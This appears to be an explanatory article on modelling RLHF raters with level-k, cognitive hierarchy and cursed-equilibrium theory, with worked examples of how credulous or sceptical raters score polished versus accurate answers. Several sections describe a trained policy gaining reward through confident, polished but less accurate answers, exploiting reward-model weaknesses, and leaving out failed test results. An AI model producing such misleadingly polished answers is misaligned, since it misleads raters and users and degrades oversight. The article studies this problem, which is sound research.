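# Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models of human raters in reward model training

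## Background: preference comparisons and levels of reasoning

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgement. People called raters (also annotators or labellers) read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then pushes the chatbot towards the kind of answer they pick. Raters make mistakes, which the standard statistical method treats as random noise around the true quality of the answers.

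Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models come from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually behave when the outcome also depends on what others do. They attribute human error to limited reasoning, in which a person thinks through only a few steps of what others might do. A rater of this kind would judge an answer using simple assumptions about its writer, for instance that the writer is honest and that a polished answer is a careful one. Where those assumptions are wrong, the rater's mistakes tend in one direction, so collecting more judgements does not average them out.

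### How comparisons become a reward model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model that has only learned to continue text from the internet reproduces the patterns in that text, including harmful ones, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique for addressing this. The modern version began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which they preferred. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers used a few hundred to a few thousand of these choices per task to fit a function that predicted what people would prefer, then trained the robot or game player to score well on it.

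*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Later systems have largely kept the outline of its three-step procedure.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to a single prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These pairs are the comparison data. The researchers used them to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, the score of an answer.
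3. The policy, meaning the system that writes the answers, produced answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards higher scores.

Nobody ranked the answers in the third step, so the reward model's score was the only measure of their quality. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted far from the model produced in step one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that such a penalty is necessary because the policy may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. A mistake that raters share is one such weakness.

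Judged by the raters' own preferences, the method worked very well. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

RLHF is now one of several training methods. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), places it alongside instruction tuning (imitation of good answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Comparison data matter most for other tasks, where quality is hard to specify and somebody has to judge. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Liu and colleagues show that this method makes the same assumption about how raters choose as reward modelling does, so a flaw in that assumption affects both.

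### The Bradley-Terry model and its view of mistakes

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score of answer A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The rationality parameter is $\beta$ (beta). At $\beta = 0$, the rater chooses at random. At $\beta = 1$, the rater picks the better answer 73% of the time when its score is one point higher, and 95% of the time when it is three points higher. At $\beta = 3$, a one-point lead is enough for the rater to pick the better answer 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

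To train the reward model, developers search for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. The scale is arbitrary too: doubling $\beta$ and halving every score gives the same predictions, which is why developers usually set $\beta$ to 1 and leave it out of the formula. (Ouyang and colleagues use the same Greek letter for the weight on their drift penalty, an unrelated quantity.)

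In this model, a mistake means choosing the lower-scoring answer. Mistakes are common when two answers are close in quality and rare when they are far apart. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes this as how the model allows for noisy or inconsistent raters. With a positive $\beta$, raters never choose the worse answer more than half the time, so if enough people judge the same pair, the majority will choose the better one. Only the gap in quality affects the chance of a mistake, so a confident tone or a neat layout has no effect of its own.

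Researchers have relaxed parts of this model. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers completely at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the expected error rate is 5% even in the clearest case. Other work, which Liu and colleagues survey, gives each rater a separate $\beta$ to reflect expertise or attention. Both changes affect the amount of noise or how it varies between raters, but a careless rater in these models only chooses more randomly and does not develop a systematic bias, such as favouring long answers over short ones.

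Suppose instead that most raters take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. The fitting procedure cannot separate tone from accuracy, so it overestimates the quality of confident answers. This error is systematic, so more data from the same kind of rater makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, acknowledges that its learning method assumes no knowledge of the teacher's type of irrationality or bias, and that this could lead to poor inferences about what the teacher wants.

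Agreement between raters is weak evidence that their judgments are correct. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so they had learned something that raters have in common. But raters who believe the same plausible falsehood also agree, and a reward model that has learned to score that falsehood highly will predict the choices of others who believe it fairly well.

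In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistency among annotators was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Pure noise should not produce such shifts, so the result counts against the assumption that rater error is noise, but it leaves open what should replace that assumption. The researchers think that many people have no settled opinion on such questions and form one on the spot from whatever cues the task provides, an explanation that does not involve levels of reasoning.

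### The guessing game

Level-k models are easiest to understand through a game from *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995). Players in groups of 15 to 18 simultaneously pick a number from 0 to 100. In one version, whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

A perfectly rational player who believes everyone else is perfectly rational will pick 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above about 44 makes sense, and repeating the argument rules out every number above 0. Everyone picking 0 is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of guesses in which each player's guess is a best response to the others' guesses. In Nagel's first rounds of this version, nobody picked 0, and the average guess was 36.7.

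A level-k model accounts for this with a chain of short steps:

- A level-0 player does not think about the others at all. Guesses at this level scatter over the whole range and average 50.
- A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and guesses two thirds of 50, which is 33.3.
- A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and guesses two thirds of 33.3, which is 22.2.

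A level-k player best-responds to players at level k−1, and so guesses $50 \times (2/3)^k$. This formula ignores the small effect of a player's own number on the average. Nagel found that guesses clustered around the values for levels 1 and 2, with few in between. The winning number was about 25, so a level-2 player would have done well, while the equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost.

Each player above level 0 is rational in the sense that their guess is the best one given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. In their survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) stress that level 0 may exist only in the minds of level-1 players, as their rough first idea of what others will do. They credit the invention of level-k models to Nagel and to two papers by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, *Experimental evidence on players' models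 of other players* (1994) and *On Players Models of Other Players* (1995). The 1995 paper tested five types of limited reasoner in games with three options per player. The results supported those types and rejected a type with fully correct expectations.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

It is a little odd for a level-2 player to be so sure that everyone else is at level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

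$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\,\tau^k}{k!}$$

where $\tau$ (tau) is the average number of steps people take; about 1.5 fitted many of the games they studied. A level-k player knows the relative shares of the levels below, and wrongly believes that nobody else has reached level k or higher. The player's belief about the share of level-h players is therefore $f(h)$ divided by the sum of $f(0)$ to $f(k-1)$.

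With $\tau = 1.5$, 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at one of these two levels, and so rescales the shares to 40% and 60%. The player expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. The same calculation for a level-3 player gives a guess of 23.9.

| Level | Share of players when tau = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
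|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

The two models agree up to level 1 and then differ, because high-level players in the cognitive hierarchy model still account for low-level ones. Camerer and colleagues consider this an advantage because beliefs become more accurate as k rises in their model, but less accurate in the level-k model. They concede that the two models fit the data about equally well. Crawford and colleagues are less convinced by the cognitive hierarchy model's Poisson distribution of levels, which is too restrictive in some applications and forces the model to include some real level-0 players. They do not think the accuracy of beliefs at high levels matters much, since few people seem to go beyond level 3.

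### Shallow reasoning and noisy choice

A player with no limit on reasoning can still miss the best option by choosing inconsistently. Economists describe this with quantal response, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the most common version, the logit form, the probability of choosing an option with value $u$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where a larger $\lambda$ (lambda) means more consistent choice. With two options and scores as the values, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\lambda$ is $\beta$. The standard reward model thus already contains a theory of human error from economics, in which people see the values correctly but choose inconsistently.

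McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built a theory of games on noisy choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses noisily and correctly allows for the noise in everyone else's choices. Camerer and colleagues contrast this with their cognitive hierarchy model, in which players best-respond to their beliefs about others, but those beliefs need not be correct.

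Which account is better depends partly on the data. Crawford and colleagues argue that the bunched guesses in the guessing game are inconsistent with any reasonable distribution of noise around equilibrium. They also cite work by Philip Haile and others showing that quantal response equilibrium, with a free choice of noise distribution, can fit any dataset with one observation per player and game, so a good fit alone explains little. The two accounts can also be combined. Applied level-k studies usually add logit errors to the choices of level-1 players and above, and Stahl and Wilson in 1995 sorted people both by their model of other players and by their ability to find the best option.

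The difference matters in practice, for example when raters compare a right, plainly written answer with a wrong, polished one. If the only problem is noise, with $\beta = 1$ and a one-point lead for the right answer, about 73 raters in 100 pick the right one, and paying them to concentrate raises that number. If the raters are instead credulous, reading each answer as if its writer were honest and its polish reflected its quality, most of them may pick the wrong one. Paying these raters to concentrate could make matters worse, because they would apply their mistaken assumptions more consistently.

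### Raters who know less than the model

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) included this problem in its 2025 research agenda under the heading "Systematic human error". The agenda's *Cognitive Science* section describes an AI model that produces text, code or actions whose quality somebody could in principle establish, even if it is not apparent at once. Human raters say which outputs they prefer, and their judgements train the model. The model has more knowledge of the task than the raters do. For example, it may write code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The agenda lists several ways such raters could introduce systematic error into training, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. The research question is how to design the process so that the outputs are good despite these errors.

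One of the agenda's smaller questions is closely related to level-k reasoning. Non-experts can judge whether to trust an expert from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and UK AISI asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. A sceptical rater would be wary of such signals. Training rewards the policy for answers that raters like, so if raters like a crisp and confident tone, the policy will learn to produce it whether or not its answers are correct.

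*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a companion section of UK AISI's agenda, calls for new ways to formalise bounded rationality in debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue and a human judges. It suggests looking at cases where the human is much more limited than the AI. Level-k would be one such formalisation, but neither section mentions it.

Level-k models might describe these raters, but developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model or something close to it. No published study appears to fit a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model to the comparison data of a deployed language model. It is also uncertain whether the idea carries over from the guessing game, because random guessing makes little sense as a starting point for someone who reads an answer. In games where one player sends another a message, researchers usually assume that a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver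 believes it. That assumption is disputable, and the predictions depend heavily on it.

Raters may also learn less from experience than players in experiments do, which would favour the level-k account. Nagel's players saw the results after each round, and their guesses moved towards zero over four rounds. Crawford and colleagues accept that people who learn from enough similar games tend to approach equilibrium, and they recommend level-k models mainly for situations where that learning has not happened. A rater who ranks a set of answers and moves on to the next prompt sees no such results. If nobody tells the rater which answer was true, the rater may learn very little from thousands of comparisons about how far to trust the writer.

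It is also possible that raters, who may spend only seconds on a pair, do not think about the writer at all. Such a rater could make the same choices as a credulous one, so choices alone cannot show that strategic reasoning took place. The two would differ once they learned that the writer had been rewarded for pleasing people like them, because the credulous rater would have a belief about the writer to revise, while the other might carry on as before.

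## Theory: how raters at different levels would compare two answers

A rater who compares two answers could be thinking about the policy, the learner or the other raters. The policy wrote the answers, perhaps in a style that earlier raters rewarded. The learner is the training process that uses the rater's choice to change the policy, so a rater might pick an answer for the change it would cause. Other raters matter if the company checks how often raters agree. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes on a similar newspaper competition. Readers won a prize for picking the faces that most other readers would pick, so they had to guess average opinion, or even what average opinion expected average opinion to be.

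Reasoning about the policy is relevant to every comparison, and economists already have a model for it.

### Rating as a sender-receiver game

In a sender-receiver game, the sender knows something the receiver needs for a decision, and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message, and then acts. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, survey experiments on the version called cheap talk, in which a message affects the players' payoffs only through the receiver's response.

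A 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gives the sender and receiver partly conflicting interests. In a simple version, the facts are a number $S$, the receiver does best by choosing an action equal to $S$, and the sender would prefer $S + b$. The constant $b$ is the sender's incentive to exaggerate. A stock analyst is in the sender's position when the analyst's bank also wants business from the companies the analyst rates. The analyst wants clients to sell bad shares and keep good ones, but also wants them to think somewhat better of every company than the facts warrant.

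Rating can be modeled as a sender-receiver game in which the policy is the sender and the rater is the receiver. $S$ is the quality of an answer, which the rater cannot see directly. The message is the answer's polish (its confident tone, tidy layout and apparent thoroughness), measured on a scale where an honest writer's polish equals $S$. The action is the score that the rater privately gives the answer. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the scores of two answers into the probability that the rater chooses each one.

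The analogy between the analyst and the policy is imperfect. An analyst with $b = 1$ wants a company worth 3 to pass for a 4 but not a 5, whereas training rewards the policy for every extra point. For the policy, $b$ therefore has to represent how far it exaggerates before something stops it, such as the penalty on drift or the limits of its skill. The policy also doesn't need to reason about raters, because rounds of training on credulous raters' choices replace a calculating sender's steps of reasoning and produce roughly the same behavior.

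In the equilibrium that standard game theory predicts, the sender reveals only the range in which $S$ falls, and the receiver correctly allows for this. Crawford and colleagues point out that the receiver's estimate is then noisy but unbiased, so the theory can explain vagueness but not successful lying. If $b$ is large enough, messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Raters who behaved like this receiver would give no weight to polish that any policy could fake.

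### Credulous and sceptical raters

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, brought limited reasoning into the study of such messages, starting from the Allies' feint at Calais before the D-Day landings in Normandy. The 2019 lecture by Crawford sets out the version in which the sender knows a fact, with $M$ for the message and $A$ for the receiver's action:

- An honest sender reports the facts, so $M = S$.
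- A credulous receiver takes the message at face value, so $A = M$.
- An exaggerating sender expects a credulous receiver and adds $b$, so $M = S + b$. A credulous receiver then does exactly what this sender wanted.
- A sceptical receiver expects the exaggeration and takes it off again, so $A = M - b$.

The chain can continue with a sender who adds $2b$ and a receiver who subtracts $2b$. If $b = 3$, an exaggerating policy gives an answer of quality 4 a polish of 7. A credulous rater scores it 7, while a sceptical rater subtracts 3 and correctly scores it 4. If further training moves the policy one more step, to a polish of 10, the same sceptical rater scores the answer 7, which is 3 too high.

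The chain starts from honesty because of how people seem to understand language. Crawford thinks people first work out a message's literal meaning, even when it comes from an enemy, and only then consider the sender's motives. Crawford describes the evidence for this as limited.

Sources number the levels differently. In the lecture's formulas, the credulous receiver is at level 0 and the sceptical one at level 1. In Crawford and colleagues' survey treatment of D-Day, a level-1 receiver still believes the sender, and distrust begins at level 2. Other authors start from a level-0 receiver who acts at random, which makes the credulous receiver level 1. Crawford and colleagues call the issue partly semantic, but a finding that "most raters are at level 1" could mean either that the policy fools most of them or that it does not. The words "credulous" and "sceptical" avoid this ambiguity.

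### One comparison worked through

In a hypothetical example, answer X has quality 6 and polish 6, and answer Y has quality 4 and polish 7. The rationality parameter is 1, and the raters can judge quality only through polish.

A credulous rater scores X at 6 and Y at 7, and so picks Y with probability 0.73. An informed rater, who could see the quality, would score them 6 and 4 and pick Y with probability 0.12. Since X is the better answer, the credulous rater is wrong nearly three times in four, compared with about one time in eight for the informed rater.

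Scepticism does not fix this if the rater discounts both answers equally. Suppose a rater is certain that the policy adds three points of polish to everything. The rater takes three points off both answers, scores X at 3 and Y at 4, and picks Y with probability 0.73, as before. The equal discounts cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. A level-k sceptic who subtracts a constant $b$ chooses with the same probabilities as a credulous rater, so their comparison data would be indistinguishable.

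Equal exaggeration cancels for the same reason. If the policy really did add three points to both answers, X would have a polish of 9 and Y would have 7. A credulous rater would then pick Y with probability 0.12, the same as the informed rater. Asking for a comparison protects raters against uniform exaggeration, whereas a credulous rater who scored one answer at a time would give scores three points too high. The credulous rater is misled in the X and Y example because only Y is exaggerated.

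To do better, a sceptical rater needs some reason to discount Y more than X. A cognitive hierarchy model can supply one, because its players expect a mixture of lower levels. Suppose the rater believes that half of all answers come from an honest writer and half from a writer who adds three points. (These are the beliefs of a level-2 player when tau is 1.) Suppose the rater also knows roughly how quality varies:

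| Quality of answer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 5% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 5% |

A polish of 7 could come from an honest answer of quality 7, which is rare, or an exaggerated answer of quality 4, which is five times as common. The rater's estimate is therefore $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 7 = 4.5$. A polish of 6 could come from an honest answer of quality 6 or an exaggerated answer of quality 3. The honest answer is five times as common in this case, so the estimate is $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 3 = 5.5$. This rater picks Y with probability 0.27.

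The rater can tell that Y looks too good to be true, but only with some idea of how rare excellent answers are and how much the policy exaggerates. Even then, the rater does less well than someone who can see the quality, because an answer with a polish of 7 might still be as good as it looks. Other cues would work as well or better, such as a confident claim with no source or a date the rater knows is wrong. If no cue differs between the two answers, scepticism doesn't help the rater choose between them.

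The sceptical rater can also be wrong. Suppose answer Z has quality 7 and polish 7, and competes with X. The sceptical rater still reads Z as a 4.5 and picks it with probability 0.27, while the credulous rater picks it, correctly, with probability 0.73. If the policy is honest more often than the sceptical rater supposes, that rater systematically underrates good answers that are well written. Crawford and colleagues note that being too clever in a level-k model can be as harmful as not being clever enough. Their example is Cao Cao, a fleeing general in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, who saw campfires along one of his two escape routes, took them for a bluff, and chose that route, where the enemy was waiting.

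### People who infer too little

Choosing Y does not show that a rater was credulous, because several other accounts of human error predict similar choices. Under one of these accounts, the choice is not an error.

The closest rival to level-k models is a theory in which people neglect the link between what others do and what those others know. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) illustrates it with a used car on sale for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the seller knows which it is, and a seller with a good car will not sell at that price. A rational buyer realizes this and refuses. A "cursed" buyer partly ignores what the seller's willingness to sell reveals. The degree of neglect, $\chi$ (chi), runs from 0 for a rational buyer to 1 for one who infers nothing. The buyer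 values the car at $1,500\chi$ dollars, and so buys a lemon if $\chi$ is above two thirds.

In general, a cursed player's belief is a weighted average of what the player thought beforehand and what a correct inference would give:

$$\text{estimate} = \chi \times (\text{average quality}) + (1 - \chi) \times (\text{correct estimate})$$

This looks like credulity and gives much the same result in the car example, but the two theories make different predictions when the message is polish. Suppose the sceptical rater above is right that half the answers are honest, half have three extra points of polish, and average quality is 5. The correct estimates are then 5.5 for X and 4.5 for Y. A cursed rater moves both estimates towards 5, so may be indifferent between the answers but will not favour Y.

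| Rater | Estimate for X | Estimate for Y | Chance of picking Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see the quality | 6 | 4 | 12% |
| Credulous | 6 | 7 | 73% |
| Sceptical, certain that both answers gained three points | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| Sceptical, expects half the answers to be honest | 5.5 | 4.5 | 27% |
| Half cursed (chi = 0.5) | 5.25 | 4.75 | 38% |
| Fully cursed (chi = 1) | 5 | 5 | 50% |

To test whether raters infer too little from polish (cursed) or too much (credulous), researchers could grade a large pool of answers and measure how much quality rises with polish. If quality rises by 0.4 points for each point of polish, a rater who uses polish correctly would pick the more polished of two answers one point apart in polish 60% of the time. The half-cursed rater would pick it 55% of the time, and the credulous rater 73%. These figures assume a rationality parameter of 1, so the researchers would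 first have to estimate the parameter from pairs whose quality the raters can see. Otherwise they could mistake a very consistent rater who uses polish correctly for a credulous one.

Raters would also differ in how they interpret what an answer leaves out. Eyster and Rabin consider election candidates who may reveal or conceal facts about themselves. Fully rational voters assume the worst of a candidate who stays silent, while cursed voters think that even a good candidate might have kept quiet. Suppose an answer includes code but no information about whether the code passed any tests. A rational rater would suspect that it had failed them. A fully cursed rater would infer nothing from the omission. A credulous rater, who expects an honest writer to admit problems, would take it as a good sign.

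Eyster and Rabin report that any value of $\chi$ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than the standard theory in all the experiments they analysed, apart from one condition in one experiment. They also suggest that full neglect could arise and persist where people know the range of possible facts and observe a great deal of other people's behaviour, but do not think about motives and never see the final outcomes. An experienced rater fits this description rather well. Raters may therefore begin credulous, while the task is new, and drift towards inferring too little, though this does not necessarily follow from the theory.

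### People who misjudge evidence

A rater could understand the writer accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion, because people handle probabilities badly. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2022) study how a persuader should deal with people who depart from Bayes' rule, the correct formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. In many of the biases they consider, the person's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct belief, whatever form the evidence took.

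One such distortion is conservatism, in which people stay too close to what they believed before. Its formula is a weighted average of the old belief and the correct new one. The formula for a cursed player has the same form, so raters' choices between answers could not separate the two. A test without a writer could separate them. In this test, a machine attaches coloured tags to good and bad answers at known rates, and people see the tags and are asked how good each answer is. A conservative person would underreact to the tags as well, but a cursed or credulous person, who has trouble reasoning about other people, should respond to them normally.

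Other distortions work in the opposite direction. People may overreact to new evidence or neglect base rates, in this case by forgetting how rare excellent answers are. A rater who forgot this would miss the clue that made Y look suspicious.

De Clippel and Zhang also discuss a bias called correlation neglect, which means treating several pieces of evidence as independent when they come from one source. It seems particularly relevant to polished answers. Suppose a rater initially thinks an answer is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a confident tone, a neat layout and a thorough appearance are each twice as common in good answers as in bad ones. If a single trained style produces all three features together, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance that the answer is good is 67%. A rater who counts them separately arrives at odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. This rater could know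 that writers exaggerate, discount each feature correctly, and still overrate the answer. Removing the features one at a time would expose the mistake, because each removal would lower the rater's estimate, while the true chance would stay at 67% until the last feature was removed.

People who reason badly are not always easier to manipulate. De Clippel and Zhang contrast a gullible person, who adopts any belief the persuader suggests, with a stubborn one, who never changes their mind. They also prove that for any two updating rules in a broad class that includes Bayes' rule, neither is better for the persuader in every situation. A credulous rater is close to the gullible extreme. A conservative rater may be harder to mislead than a rational one, but also learns less from a good answer.

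How evidence arrives may matter too. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that the earlier work allows the persuader only one piece of evidence, and studies gradual disclosure instead. Azrieli and Das, in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a persuader never gains by giving a rational person information in stages, but often gains by doing so with a conservative one. A long answer or a multi-turn conversation is more like the staged case. If the same content persuaded raters more in stages than all at once, that would be a reason to think they mishandle evidence rather than have a mistaken idea of the writer.

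### Ignorance and taste

Many raters surely do not know the subject, but to favour Y they must also believe something about polish. A rater with no idea which answer is right, and no view about what polish means, would pick Y half the time. Ignorance of the subject is better seen as a condition for the other accounts, since a rater who could see the quality would not need to guess it from the style.

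This suggests comparing raters with different levels of expertise. Credulous raters should depend less on polish as they learn more about the subject, because they can better judge the content. A rater who knows little about the subject but understands how the policy was trained could also do fairly well, by treating suspicious polish as a cue. Understanding the subject and understanding the policy are separate skills, and a study that measured only expertise would confound the two.

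Some raters may know that Y is less accurate but still prefer it as a matter of taste, because it is pleasant to read. In that case there may be no mistake to correct. Suppose a rater sees the quality of both answers and also values each point of polish as much as three points of quality. X is then worth $6 + 3 \times 6 = 24$ and Y is worth $4 + 3 \times 7 = 25$, so the rater picks Y with probability 0.73, as the credulous rater does. The Bradley-Terry model describes this rater correctly, and a company that "corrected" the choice would be overriding a real preference. A weight of three is high, but a smaller weight would be enough to favor Y if the answers were closer in quality.

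The simplest way to separate taste from credulity is to tell raters which answer is right. Credulous raters should then switch to X, while those with a strong taste for polish should stay with Y. Asking raters to score accuracy and enjoyment separately would also help, because only the credulous raters would call Y more accurate.

Revealing the right answer cannot separate credulity from ignorance or from most faults in handling evidence, since nearly everyone would then move towards X. Information about the writer's incentives separates more of the accounts. Suppose researchers tell raters that Y came from a system trained to be chosen, and X from one trained to be correct:

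| Account | Likely change in the choice of Y |
|---|---|
| Credulous reading | A large fall, because the rater now discounts Y alone |
| Cursed reasoning | A small fall, because the rater makes too little of the writer's motives |
| Misjudged evidence | A fall that is too small or too large, depending on the bias |
| Ignorance of the subject | A fall from 50%, if the rater thinks about the writer |
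| Taste for polish | No change |

Information can change which answer a level-k rater prefers only if it bears differently on the two answers. A general warning that AI systems exaggerate would lead the rater to discount X and Y equally, and the discounts would cancel. If such a warning had no effect on raters' choices, that would not show they had ignored it.

An experiment on lying by Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, shows one way to combine these tests. It examined whether people who tell the truth when a lie would pay do so because they prefer honesty or because of how they expect the listener to respond. The 160 main subjects played two communication games in teams of two. Before choosing, each subject wrote to their teammate what they expected the other side to do and which move they recommended. The computer then picked one teammate's choice at random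 to count for both, which gave each subject a reason to explain their real thinking. The same subjects later reported a dice roll for money with no listener, so beliefs about a listener could not affect their reports. Lafky and colleagues concluded that beliefs about the other side mattered more than a preference for honesty.

A version of the experiment for raters could put two people on a team, have each explain to the other which answer to choose and why, and then ask both to judge answers whose accuracy they already know. Their choices in the last task would show whether they prefer polished answers for the polish itself, and their explanations would show whether they had thought about the writer.

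## Theory: what a reward model learns from a mixture of raters

A company that pools its raters' choices usually does not know which raters are credulous and which are sceptical. It fits a single score to each answer to account for all the raters' choices. How wrong the scores are depends first on whether the raters' mistakes are random or tend in the same direction.

### Random clicks and shared mistakes

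Consider answers X and Y again. X has quality 6 and polish 6, while Y has quality 4 and polish 7. Suppose that every rater can see the quality, but that a share $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of them click at random. The probability that a rater picks X is then

$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(X)-r(Y))}}$$

Attentive raters pick X over Y 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2 points in the Bradley-Terry model. If one rater in five clicks at random, the overall figure falls to 80% and the gap to 1.4. If nine in ten click at random, X still wins 54% of the time, and the gap is 0.15. The gap shrinks but never changes sign, because random clicks are equally likely to land on X or Y.

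Random clicks compress the gaps between learned rewards, wide gaps more than narrow ones. If one rater in five clicks at random, a six-point gap shrinks to 2.2. This can slow training, since *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives its answers similar scores. Christiano and colleagues assume a fixed rate of random answers, which undoes the compression if the rate is about right.

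Now suppose that nobody can see the quality. Of the raters, 60% are credulous and 40% are sceptical in the way described earlier, expecting half of all answers to be honest. The credulous raters pick Y 73% of the time and the sceptical ones 27%, so the overall probability of Y is

$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.269 = 0.546$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.546/0.454) \approx 0.19$ points in favour of the worse answer. X still wins a majority by chance in about 15% of samples of 100 comparisons, but in less than 0.2% of samples of 1,000.

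In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same algebra to a different cause. They suggest that stress or distress during the work may change what raters reward. If so, the reward model fits an average over the raters' states of mind. Shifts in a consistent direction do not average out, even if raters do not influence one another. This is a hypothesis, and they have not measured stress, but the argument applies to any unrecorded difference between raters, including their level of reasoning.

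Which response the reward model favours depends on how firmly each group of raters chooses, as well as on the group's size. If the 40% could see the quality, they would pick Y only 12% of the time. The overall share choosing Y would drop to 48.6%, and the reward model would narrowly favour X even though most raters were still credulous.

### Why the other answers matter: Borda count

With only two answers, the reward model favours whichever one raters pick more often. With three or more, it may not.

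Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, and irrationality. A rater's level of reasoning also fits the definition, though they do not discuss it. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater picks the answer over the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

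The reason is fairly simple, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof. Training adjusts the score of an answer A until the win rate that the model predicts for A, averaged over its opponents B, equals the average win rate in the data:

$$\text{Borda}(A) = \text{average over } B \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

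The right-hand side rises with $r(A)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Only the averages have to match. The model can be wrong about a particular pair as long as errors on other pairs make up for it. (Random clicks pull every Borda count towards one half in proportion, which is why they leave the ranking alone.)

We can see what this does to a mixture of levels by adding a third answer, W, with quality 5 and polish 5. The credulous 60% go by polish and rank the answers Y, X, W. The sceptical 40% estimate X at 5.5, W at 5 and Y at 4.5, so they rank the answers correctly, as X, W, Y. For simplicity, we assume that raters always pick the answer they rank higher.

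| Answer | Chosen over X | Chosen over Y | Chosen over W | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Y | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| W | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

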